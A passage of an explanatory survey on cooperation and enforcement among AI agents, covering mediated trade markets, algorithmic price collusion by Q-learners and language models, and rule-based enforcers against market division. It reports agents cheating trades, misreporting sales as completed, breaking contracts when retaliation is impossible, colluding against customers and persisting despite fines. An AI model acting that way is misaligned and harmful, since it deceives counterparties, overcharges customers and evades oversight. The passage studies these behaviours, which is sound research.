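Most of the experiments in the last section compared punishment with few or no alternatives. In a July 2026 study, *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Eugene Ng and Bingquan Shen compared peer punishment with seven alternatives in the same market, some of which prevent cheating instead of penalizing it.

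### The trade game

Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and earned 3 for each unit it consumed of either of the other two goods. It earned nothing from consuming its own good, so it had to barter. If two agents swapped one unit each, both gained a net 2 points.

An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. An agent that cheated on a one-for-one swap gained 3 points instead of 2, because it kept the unit it owed, and its victim lost 1 point instead of gaining 2. Each agent could trade only with its seven to nine neighbours but could message everyone, and it saw a record of its past dealings with each partner. The agents were prompted to maximize their own points and told that they owed nobody loyalty.

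In round 51, Ng and Shen added 4 agents programmed to offer goods as bait and never deliver. They raised the number of these cheats to 8 in round 101 and 16 in round 151, when cheats made up almost half the market. Ng and Shen call the original 18 agents honest, although those agents were free to cheat too, and the study's totals include only the points of the original agents.

The agents could talk freely under all eight arrangements:

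| Arrangement | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Communication only | Nothing |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent, which starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after an honest trade or towards 0 after a defection |
| Network rewiring | Agents see the same scores, and can cut links to neighbours and ask for new ones |
| Contracts | Two agents can sign terms for a trade, and one that breaks them pays the other 6 points |
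| Mediation | A neutral program carries out a trade for agents that delegate it |
| External governance | A program watches for cheating and low activity, and responds with a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then a three-round suspension |
| Complaints to a judge | Filing a complaint costs 1 point. A guilty agent pays 5 and the victim receives 3, while a false complaint costs the filer another 2 |
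| Costly sanctions | An agent can anonymously give up 1 point to take 3 from any other agent |

### What the honest agents earned

The table shows the average points per honest agent in each stage:

| Arrangement | No cheats | 4 cheats | 8 cheats | 16 cheats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1352 |
| External governance | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1288 |
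| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1130 |
| Reputation | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

The market survived even without enforcement. With communication alone, the honest agents earned only 11% less in the last stage than in the first, although 16 cheats had joined them. An agent that never delivers is easy to recognize, and its victims can stop trading with it. Four of the seven other arrangements made the market work worse than it did with communication alone.

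Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, with one model, so small differences mean little. When they later tried a new kind of cheat meant to do more harm in the mediated market, the honest agents' total rose by 14%. They attribute this to the extra trading partners, but it may be chance. If chance can move a total that far, the order of the five arrangements in the middle of the table is uncertain. The results are clearer for mediation, which came out 29% above communication alone, and for complaints and sanctions, which came out 30% and 43% below it.

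### Why punishment did worse than doing nothing

Ng and Shen attribute the failure of sanctions to second-order free riding, which would explain why sanctions didn't help, but not why they did harm. If nobody had punished, the agents should have earned about as much as with communication alone. Instead they earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before there were any cheats to punish.

The agents may have punished each other. Every point spent on a sanction destroys four in total. If sanctions account for the whole gap of 129 points per agent, the eighteen agents spent about 580 points on them in 50 rounds, or about two thirds of a point per agent per round. Antisocial punishment like that in Teo's experiment would fit this, and anonymity would have made it safe. Alternatively, the agents may have traded less because they feared sanctions. A count of who punished whom would settle the question,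 but the study doesn't report one.

Ng and Shen's explanation for the judge's poor result is incomplete in the same way. They think the filing fee and the fine for false complaints deterred victims from complaining. But a victim with a valid complaint paid 1 point and received 3, so complaining was profitable. An unused judge also would not have changed earnings, yet the agents earned 35% less than with communication alone in the first stage.

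Adding the programmed cheats also biased the test against punishment. A fine can deter only an agent that might change its behaviour, and these cheats could not change theirs. Honest agents gave up points to punish them, which lowered the total, while the cheats' own losses were not counted. Sanctions might work better against offenders that respond to incentives, but the first stage had only such agents, and its results give little reason for optimism.

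Network rewiring avoids these losses, because cutting a link takes no points from anyone. It works like the discriminatory AI in Booker and colleagues' model, which refuses to help defectors. Reputation scores without link cutting did worse than no scores at all, at least in this run. One weakness is that a new cheat starts with a perfect score, which stays above one half until its seventh defection.

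These scores were at least accurate, because the program recorded every defection. Ratings are less reliable if a fraud can pass for a completed sale. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even under ordinary instructions, about 15% of the tested sellers' deals were recorded as completed although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. When sellers were instructed to exploit other traders, the figure was 33%.

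### How a neutral party prevents cheating

Before trading began, the agents proposed designs for the mediator and voted on them. If both parties delegate a trade to the mediator, it swaps the goods at the same moment, so neither can cheat. The design also specifies what happens if only one party delegates. For example, the mediator could cancel the trade, and the agent that delegated would keep its goods.

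Mediation has no second-order free riders because each agent that delegates protects its own trade. An honest agent loses nothing by delegating, since the service was free and the agent gives up only the chance to cheat.

The agents used the mediator for 57.8% of their trades, and no agent cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating even when agents did not use it. But agents may have skipped the mediator only with partners they already trusted, which would produce the same figures.

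Mediation was also the only arrangement under which earnings rose at every stage. The agents may have been getting better at trading, rather than benefiting from the growing number of cheats, and a 200-round run without cheats would be needed to separate the two effects. Mediation's advantage over communication alone grew from 13% in the first stage to 44% in the last, which suggests that mediation mattered more as cheats became common.

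A real mediator would probably charge for its work. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes comparisons of this kind for largely ignoring the financial cost of the mechanisms. About 4,800 of the 8,330 trades went through the mediator, or around 535 per honest agent if cheats never delegated. The advantage over communication alone was 347 points, so a fee of roughly 0.65 points per party, a third of what each side gains from a one-for-one swap, would have cancelled it, assuming that agents went on using the mediator as often.

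The mediator was also incorruptible because it was part of the simulation, and the agents had chosen its rules before any cheating occurred. Commercial systems can't assume an incorruptible mediator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, describes payment systems where a third agent checks the work before releasing the money, and warns that a seller could bribe that agent. The same weakness made a strong institution fail in Abdallah and colleagues' model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a program that both sides can inspect. The program holds the payment and blocks any action that the agent cannot prove is within the contract.

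### Equality and hostile agents

Mediation made the honest agents richer on average than external governance did, but less equal. The Gini coefficient was 0.221 under mediation and 0.068 under governance, the lowest of any method. Two randomly chosen agents' totals differed by about 690 points on average under mediation and 175 under governance. The economist Amartya Sen proposed adjusting for inequality by multiplying the average by one minus the Gini coefficient, which gives 1212 for mediation and 1200 for governance. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how much equality matters.

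The governance program, which Ng and Shen adapted from one designed to police price collusion, also penalized agents that produced or traded too little. This may have pushed all the agents towards similar earnings.

Ng and Shen then tested mediation against hostile agents that also ran on DeepSeek-V3 and could send messages. They wrote six versions of the hostile agents' instructions, revising each to fix the failures of the last. The strongest version combined misleading messages about other traders with insincere offers, and reduced the honest agents' total by 13.3%, from 1556 to 1350. In the first 50 rounds of the attack, honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less often. A mediator can guarantee a trade that two agents agree on, but can't help agents who no longer trust each other enough to agree.

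Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken", because the honest agents' earnings stayed above zero. That is a low standard, which even costly sanctions met against the programmed cheats. Ng and Shen developed the attack only against mediation, so it's unclear how much it would have harmed the other arrangements.

### Contracts and mediators in simpler games

Contracts did much better in a comparison presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models play each other in four dilemmas:

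- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector gets 3 from a cooperator, who gets nothing.
- In a public goods game for three, the pot grows by a factor of 1.5.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over most of its money to a partner that will quadruple it. The partner decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.
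- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 2 more than the lower price and the other earns 2 less, so each wants to undercut the other.

Every model had instructions to maximize its own points. In a single game without any mechanism, the recent models defected nearly every time, including those that answered without lengthy reasoning. The gap that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found between reasoning and ordinary models had therefore largely disappeared in these games. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though less in the public goods game.

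Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. A mediator in these games chooses moves for the players that delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate when both players delegate and defect when only one does. If the partner delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. If the partner acts alone, delegating is as good as defecting. A selfish player therefore never loses by delegating. This mediator punishes a player that refuses to delegate, unlike one that only cancels trades, and the punishment doesn't lower the punisher's own payoff.

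A contract sets payments between the players for each move, and takes effect only if everyone signs. If it makes any defector pay the other player 2 points, cooperating becomes the better move whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1, because the two payments cancel out.

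The scores below run from 0 (what players earn when all defect) to 1 (what they earn when all cooperate). The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with a longer record that includes their former partners | 0.23 | – |
| New partners, with a record of their own recent games | 0.32 | – |
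| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection favoured cooperation under these mechanisms by removing the models that used them badly. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate and sometimes chose its moves at random to remain unpredictable.

Some of the deals behind these averages were unequal. Under contracts, the Gemini model without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

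Repetition lost much of its effect when partners changed. A victim can punish a fixed partner in the next round, but when partners change, the defector next meets a stranger, so deterring it takes third-party punishment. The models did punish in this way, defecting 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. They were much worse at rewarding cooperation, and even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

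A player that defects to punish a defector gets a defection on its own record, which its next partner may punish. Scores were lower with the longer record, even though it shows whom the player was defecting against and so should prevent this. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the additional history became clutter, whereas a contract states plainly how each move will affect a player's payoff. He cautions that the ranking applies to these versions of the mechanisms. A reputation system that let agents agree on how to judge a record might do better.

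### Why contracts failed in the market

The difference arises partly because agents in CoopEval's games could earn close to nothing without a contract, so almost any enforceable agreement was an improvement. In the market, agents already traded profitably with partners they knew, and a contract gave them little in return for the extra steps.

The market also required more of those steps. Players in CoopEval voted on one contract for the whole game and then signed it, whereas agents in the market had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each trade. They created 4,817 contracts and rejected or ignored 30% of them.

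Carrying out a contract was harder too. CoopEval's program transferred payments automatically, so a player could not sign a contract it was unable to keep. In the market, an agent needed to have the goods, and agents breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due (21.3%). Few of these breaches can have been profitable, since withholding one unit saves 1 point and the penalty is 6. The programmed cheats may have committed some of them, and in other cases agents may have promised more than they had. That mistake is common even among newer models. All five that Wang and colleagues tested tried to sell the same item to several buyers, more often under deadlines.

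Ng and Shen blame the poor result on low trade, since they counted 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with communication alone. But by this count trade was 78% lower with contracts, while earnings were only 7% lower. Either the contracted trades were much larger or the count leaves out trades that agents made without a contract. Contracts also protected the agents once cheats were common. Earnings with contracts held steady as cheats arrived, and in the last stage they were slightly higher than with communication alone, 287 to 283. Total earnings were lower with contracts mostly because of the overhead in the earlier stages.

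Contracts can also discourage useful trade in other settings. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents had to cross a board on which each needed coloured chips from the other. On boards where neither could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with a contract that a program carried out automatically. The rate fell to 46% when the contract was an ordinary conversation that a language model had to interpret at each turn. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of moves, usually slightly too few. But agents proposed half as many additional deals with the conversational kind, often because they thought the contract already met their needs.

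If nothing enforces a contract, capable models often break it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol as customers and suppliers over several weeks of deliveries. Each model's partner kept to the contract until the model broke it, then stopped cooperating. The models broke the contract in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Telling the models not to break contracts, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches considerably but lowered the models' earnings.

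### Cooperation between sellers

A mechanism that makes agents keep their promises will also enforce promises that harm outsiders. In CoopEval's traveler's dilemma, for example, the sellers cooperate by keeping the price at 5 instead of competing it down to 2. Contracts raised the sellers' average earnings from 2.2 to 4.1, and mediation raised them to 4.0. The benchmark counts both increases as successes, since it includes no customers whose losses could lower the score. Tewolde acknowledges the problem and argues that future tests should measure who loses from cooperation.

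## Pricing algorithms: punishment that supports collusion and an enforcer that reduces it

The sellers in CoopEval's traveler's dilemma needed a contract or a mediator to keep prices high. Sellers can also keep prices high without either if each answers a price cut with one of its own, much as a Retaliator answers a dangerous attack. The seller who cuts first wins some customers for a while but loses more than it gained in the price war that follows. The threat of a price war keeps the sellers cooperating at their customers' expense, and simple learning programs may discover this strategy without anyone telling them to collude.

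### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two programs sell similar products in a simulated market. Both choose a price at the same moment, round after round. The share of customers who buy from seller i is

qᵢ = e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 stands for customers who buy neither product. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the seller earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

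If each seller charges what is best for itself given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, which serves as the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92. When the two programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. The formula gives the following results, where the customers' surplus is what the products are worth to customers beyond the price they pay:

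| | Price | Profit per seller | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.715 |
| Most common learned price | 1.78 | 0.322 | 0.443 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.327 |

At 1.78, the two sellers together earn about 0.20 more than under competition, and customers are about 0.27 worse off.

The programs used Q-learning, like Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it had to learn what to do in 225 situations. The programs chose prices at random at first, but did so less and less often as the rounds went on. Each pair played until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which typically took several hundred thousand rounds. Calvano and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 pairs for each combination of settings.

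They measured collusion by how far profits had risen from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). The figure was 85% in the main setting and ranged from 70% to 90% depending on how the programs learned. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies again. The other program cut its price too, and both returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, however large the forced cut was.

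The formula shows why more than 95% of the forced price cuts were unprofitable. A seller that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.58 earns 0.353 in that round, a gain of 0.03. In the next round, both sellers charge about 1.55 and earn 0.25 each. The undercutter then earns 0.07 less than it did before the cut, a loss more than twice its gain, and the price war continues after that round.

### Whether the price war is a punishment

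High prices can also result from poor exploration. A program that stops experimenting before it discovers that undercutting is profitable will keep its price high even if nobody would retaliate. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews several studies that support this explanation. In one, short-sighted programs priced competitively once they updated their estimates for prices they had not tried as well as those they had. In another, programs that could not punish still reached high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can keep prices high forever without punishment.

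Calvano and colleagues had anticipated this objection. When their programs cared little about future profits, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the spacing of the available prices. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, also gained little. In about half the pairs, neither program could have done better against the other's strategy, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2%. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back.

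Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and stopped all learning before testing them. They confirmed that a one-round undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced a program to raise its price instead, which benefits its rival, the rival responded with a price cut in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, the two strategies led back to the same prices from all 225 situations, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same result in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

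The response to price increases does not rule out punishment, because a rule that punishes every departure from the usual price will punish increases too, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge. Their calculation of the best possible plan against each program is stronger evidence. A seller that knew its rival's strategy and could keep deviating for as long as it liked would have raised its profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their strategies stabilized, as in the original study, the average gain was still 10.4%.

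This conflicts with the 0.2% loss in the original study. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that study checked only one-time price changes, after which the seller returned to its old strategy. If so, the price war deters the simplest form of cheating but would not stop a rival able to plan around it. None of the programs found such a plan, so prices stayed high.

The arrangement also depends on the particular pair, since a program that has learned to discipline one rival can't immediately discipline a new one. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also switched partners but allowed no further learning, and the price gain over competition fell by 80%.

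*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer, faster learning method that can set any price and can reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. Punishment made one-round undercutting unprofitable in 36% of simulations. In the rest, undercutting would typically have gained only a few hundredths of a percent, so a program had little to learn from trying it. Learning sellers therefore do sometimes develop punishment that deters undercutting, but high prices are poor evidence that they have.

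### Language-model sellers

Q-learning may not matter much in practice. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that it is widespread in commercial pricing. It also needs long and costly training. Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and kept notes for itself. Its prompt told it to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

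Fish and colleagues ran each of two versions of the prompt 21 times. The first told agents not to undermine profitability, and the second reminded them that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. They averaged 1.69 with the second and were higher with the first, where profits came close to those of a monopoly.

The agents' notes suggest that they set prices partly to avoid retaliation. Of 239 sentences about price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then went back to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which may account for some of the change, but replacing the notes with sentences about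 undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

Actual retaliation was mild. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, an agent whose rival had charged 0.10 less in one round charged about 0.01 less in the next, and with the other prompt about 0.002 less. By comparison, the Q-learners in the example above cut their prices by 13%. The figures for the two prompts are averages, so a few reprisals may have been sharp, but the agents seem to have kept prices high more because they expected a price war if they cut them than because a rival would actually have started one.

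In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt without the reminder. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 in every round would have reached 89%, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers, rounds or runs. GPT-5.2 still overcharged customers but was worse than the Q-learners at turning high prices into profit.

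Small changes in the set-up can make a large difference:

- Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high even for identical products if they saw the raw price history and set one price per round. Agents that got a summary, and only periodically issued a set of probabilities for different prices, moved towards competition.
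- Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured prices 22% above the competitive level when sellers were alike. The figure fell to 10% when they differed in patience and to 7% when one had better data. Adding sellers also broke up the collusion, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not.

Sellers can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two language-model firms decide how much of two goods to produce. Each good's price was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total amount of that good on sale. In the main setting, each firm could make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and each had the lower cost for a different good. The firms often ended up producing one good each. A firm that had left a market did not return, although it could have earned more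 in the short run by returning. Lin and colleagues infer that expected retaliation kept it out, but they did not test this by forcing a firm to re-enter.

### Remedies from outside

If sellers enforce high prices on each other, an outside enforcer has to make collusion less profitable than competition. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market that Fish and colleagues used. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a competitor that priced at random worked best and pushed prices below the benchmark for a market with such an entrant.

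The damages grew with the harm to customers. In an economic model that Garra draws on, damages that rise with the overcharge lower the price that a cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine does not, because it is the same whether the overcharge is large or small. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) instead proposes a market rule that weakens the sellers' own enforcement, the threat of future losses that keeps a seller from undercutting.

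### The governance-graph experiment

The most detailed test of an outside enforcer is in *Institutional AI* (January 2026), which uses Lin and colleagues' market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues gave two firms run by language models a public rulebook called a governance graph. It lists every status a firm can have, such as "warned" or "fined", and the conditions for moving from one to another. Ng and Shen later adapted this approach for the trade market described earlier.

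A detector, which uses fixed rules and no language model, looks for four things in the public record:

- firms changing their quantities sharply in the same direction at once
- firms producing similar quantities for many rounds in a row
- one firm dominating a good
- a firm concentrating on one good

When the detector finds enough evidence, a second program, the controller, imposes the penalty that the rulebook prescribes. A firm first gets a warning. If the pattern continues, it loses 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, the controller can suspend the firm for a few rounds, during which it produces nothing. A firm that spreads its production over both goods for two rounds in a row gets a credit towards a lower fine. The controller never changes a firm's decisions. There is no second-order free-rider problem, because the controller loses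 nothing by punishing.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this enforcement with no rules and with an unenforced written prohibition. The prohibition told firms not to coordinate quantities, divide the market or hold back output, and warned that they might be monitored. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 per pairing.

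Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored the severity of collusion in each run by how far two measures, concentration and specialization, were above their values under competition. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good. It is 0.5 when two firms split the market equally and 1 when one firm has the whole market. Specialization is the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their average. It is 0 when the firm makes equal amounts of both goods and 1 when it makes only one.

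| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average profit of both firms over a run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the average severity in all six pairings. The prohibition made no reliable difference, and two firms running GPT-5 Mini divided the market more under the prohibition than without any rules.

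The controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat alone was not enough to produce this result. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, or almost five fines per run. Many firms therefore kept dividing the market after the first warning, or returned to it later. The controller suspended firms only 12 times and rejected another 244 suspensions because the pattern had not lasted long enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterrence, pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion per round, S is the penalty and p is the probability of incurring it. In this market, a firm earns 1,444 per round under competition and 1,800 if the firms divide the goods perfectly, so Δπ is 356. A 35% fine takes 630, which deters a firm only if it expects a fine in at least 56% of rounds. The required probability falls to 26% for a 75% fine and 20% for a 100% fine, so higher fines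 can deter firms even if the detector misses many violations.

### How far the result can be trusted

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the detector's thresholds from theory and pilot runs, tried several combinations of fines and credits, and kept one that reduced severe collusion. They fixed the rules before collecting the 90 reported runs, so they could not have chosen the rules to fit those runs. But they tuned and tested the enforcer in the same market, and with these settings it might do much worse in another.

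The experiment also had only two firms, which could not communicate with each other. With five equal firms, concentration would be 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the 0.65 limit that a firm must get below to earn relief would be much further above the level for equal firms.

A more serious problem is that the controller fined firms for concentration and specialization, and the study counts lower concentration and specialization as success. Firms also received notices each round with advice to diversify across goods. A firm that followed this advice could avoid fines and improve the study's results even if its customers paid no less.

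The notices also make it hard to say what caused the improvement. Firms under enforcement received fines, regular updates on their status and instructions for regaining good standing, while firms under the written prohibition received only a fixed text. The comparison is good evidence that the whole package works better than a written prohibition. Testing the same notices without fines would show how much the fines contributed.

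### Telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation

The market-division score can be a very poor measure of harm. The table below applies the price formula and the study's scoring rules to four patterns of production. The quantities show how much each firm produces of its cheaper good and its more expensive good.

| Pattern | Quantities | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' surplus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
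| Competition | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 | None |
| Perfect division at the monopoly price | 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 | Severe |
| Division with high output | 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 3,613 | Severe |
| Output held back, market shared | 30 and 30 | 70 | 1,500 | 1,800 | None |

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, each firm in the original experiment often settled near 80 units of the good it could make more cheaply and 5 of the other. This counts as severe collusion, yet it saves resources, and customers pay less than under competition while the firms earn slightly less. If both firms instead made 30 of each good, customers would pay the full monopoly price, but the score would show no collusion. The detector's rule about similar quantities might still flag this case, but the reported results would not count it.

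The profit figures give a reason to take this seriously. Under competition, the two firms would together earn 2,889 per round, so the unregulated firms' average total of 79,829 equals about 28 rounds of competitive profit. Lin and colleagues' games lasted 50 rounds. If the new games lasted at least 28, the firms earned no more by dividing the market than they would have by competing. That would fit firms that specialized but produced too much to keep prices up. Lin and colleagues, who did measure customers' losses, likewise found that many models divided markets but only a few held back output at customers' expense. In one run where GPT-4.1 held back output, customers' surplus fell to about 73% of its competitive level.

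Enforcement changed what the firms did, but the experiment doesn't establish that customers gained. The drop in profits under enforcement doesn't show this either, because fines account for an unknown part of the drop.

The detector would have similar trouble outside markets. If the agents in the credit-pool example each kept to an equal share every day, their behavior would exactly match the rule about similar quantities. Researchers call the difficulty of telling such cooperation from collusion the boundary problem.

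Looking for punishment instead would not solve the problem. Calvano and colleagues follow other economists in defining collusion as the use of strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones, and they suggest that authorities could test suspected pricing programs in simulated markets. A test for punishment would miss sellers that keep prices high without punishing anyone. It could also mistake a program that cuts its price after any disturbance for one that is enforcing a cartel. A similar test in the credit pool would flag the agents that fine heavy users.

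Collusion harms customers, so an enforcer would do better to measure prices or customers' surplus directly. This is easy in a simulation, but in a real market the enforcer would have to estimate the competitive price from costs and demand. The sellers know their costs best and have a reason to overstate them.

### If the enforcer serves the sellers

The rulebook works the same way whatever the detector flags. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the same warnings and fines could protect auctions or shared resources with a different detector, but the same flexibility means they could also be used to protect a cartel.

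Suppose two firms have divided the market perfectly and set the detector to flag any firm that makes the other's good. An intruder does best by making 20 units of that good, which raises its own profit from 1,800 to 2,000, cuts its rival's from 1,800 to 1,200, and lowers the good's price from 70 to 60. The lowest fine would take 35% of the intruder's 2,000, or 700, so entering is unprofitable if the controller fines it at least 29% of the time. By the same calculation, the original enforcer had to impose that fine at least 56% of the time to deter the firms from dividing the market, so the fine can sustain this cartel at a lower rate of enforcement than it needs to prevent it.

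Sellers would have good reasons to prefer such an enforcer to price wars. A price war lowers everyone's profits and gives customers a few rounds of low prices, whereas a fine takes money only from the seller that broke the rule, and the others could share it. A written rule would also apply to newcomers at once, while the Q-learners had to learn to cooperate again with each new partner.

Publishing the rulebook offers some protection, because customers and regulators could read which behaviour it punishes. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also attach a digital fingerprint to each version, so an operator can't secretly change the rules. But the fingerprint only proves which rules were in force, and a cartel would keep its rulebook private.

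Whether an enforcer benefits from supporting the cartel depends on where its income comes from. In this market, customers spend 4,644 per round on each good under competition and 4,200 under the cartel. A marketplace that takes a percentage of sales would therefore earn less by enforcing the cartel's rules, while one that takes a percentage of the sellers' profits would earn more.

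## Retaliation against punishers and escalation between language models

Firms in the market-division experiment could not retaliate against the controller because the rules gave them no way to fine it. The third parties in Zurich had the same protection. In other settings, the target of a sanction can often retaliate, and when it can, the sanction ends the dispute only if the target accepts it.

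### When people can punish their punisher

The economist Nikos Nikiforakis removed this protection from a public goods game. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) reports that cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment. The figures below come from an earlier working paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), and may differ from the published ones.

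Sixty students played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each had 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Members then saw what the others had contributed and could buy punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings from the pot stage. In a third stage, anyone who had received points could buy points against the people who had assigned them. The computer gave the players new labels every round, so nobody could take revenge in a later round. The same students also played ten rounds without punishment, and two further sessions allowed punishment but no revenge.

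| | Fixed groups | Groups reshuffled every round |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions that met with revenge | 30% | 25% |
| Share of that revenge that was harsher than the sanction | 41% | 13% |
| Average contribution without punishment | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Average contribution with punishment and revenge | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Average contribution with punishment only | 14.8 | 10.4 |
| Last-round contribution with punishment and revenge | 2.7 | 3.1 |
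| Last-round contribution with punishment only | 12.5 | 9.3 |

(The working paper gives 3.8 for the reshuffled groups, but its three sessions average 5.0.) The comparison with punishment alone somewhat overstates the damage, because the students in those two sessions also contributed more when nobody could punish.

Escalation was uncommon. About 12% of sanctions in fixed groups and 3% in reshuffled groups drew a harsher reply. The prospect of revenge probably did more harm than revenge itself, since people in the fixed groups imposed only 91 of the 720 sanctions they could have. One student bought 77 points, failed to raise the group's contributions, and eventually contributed less too.

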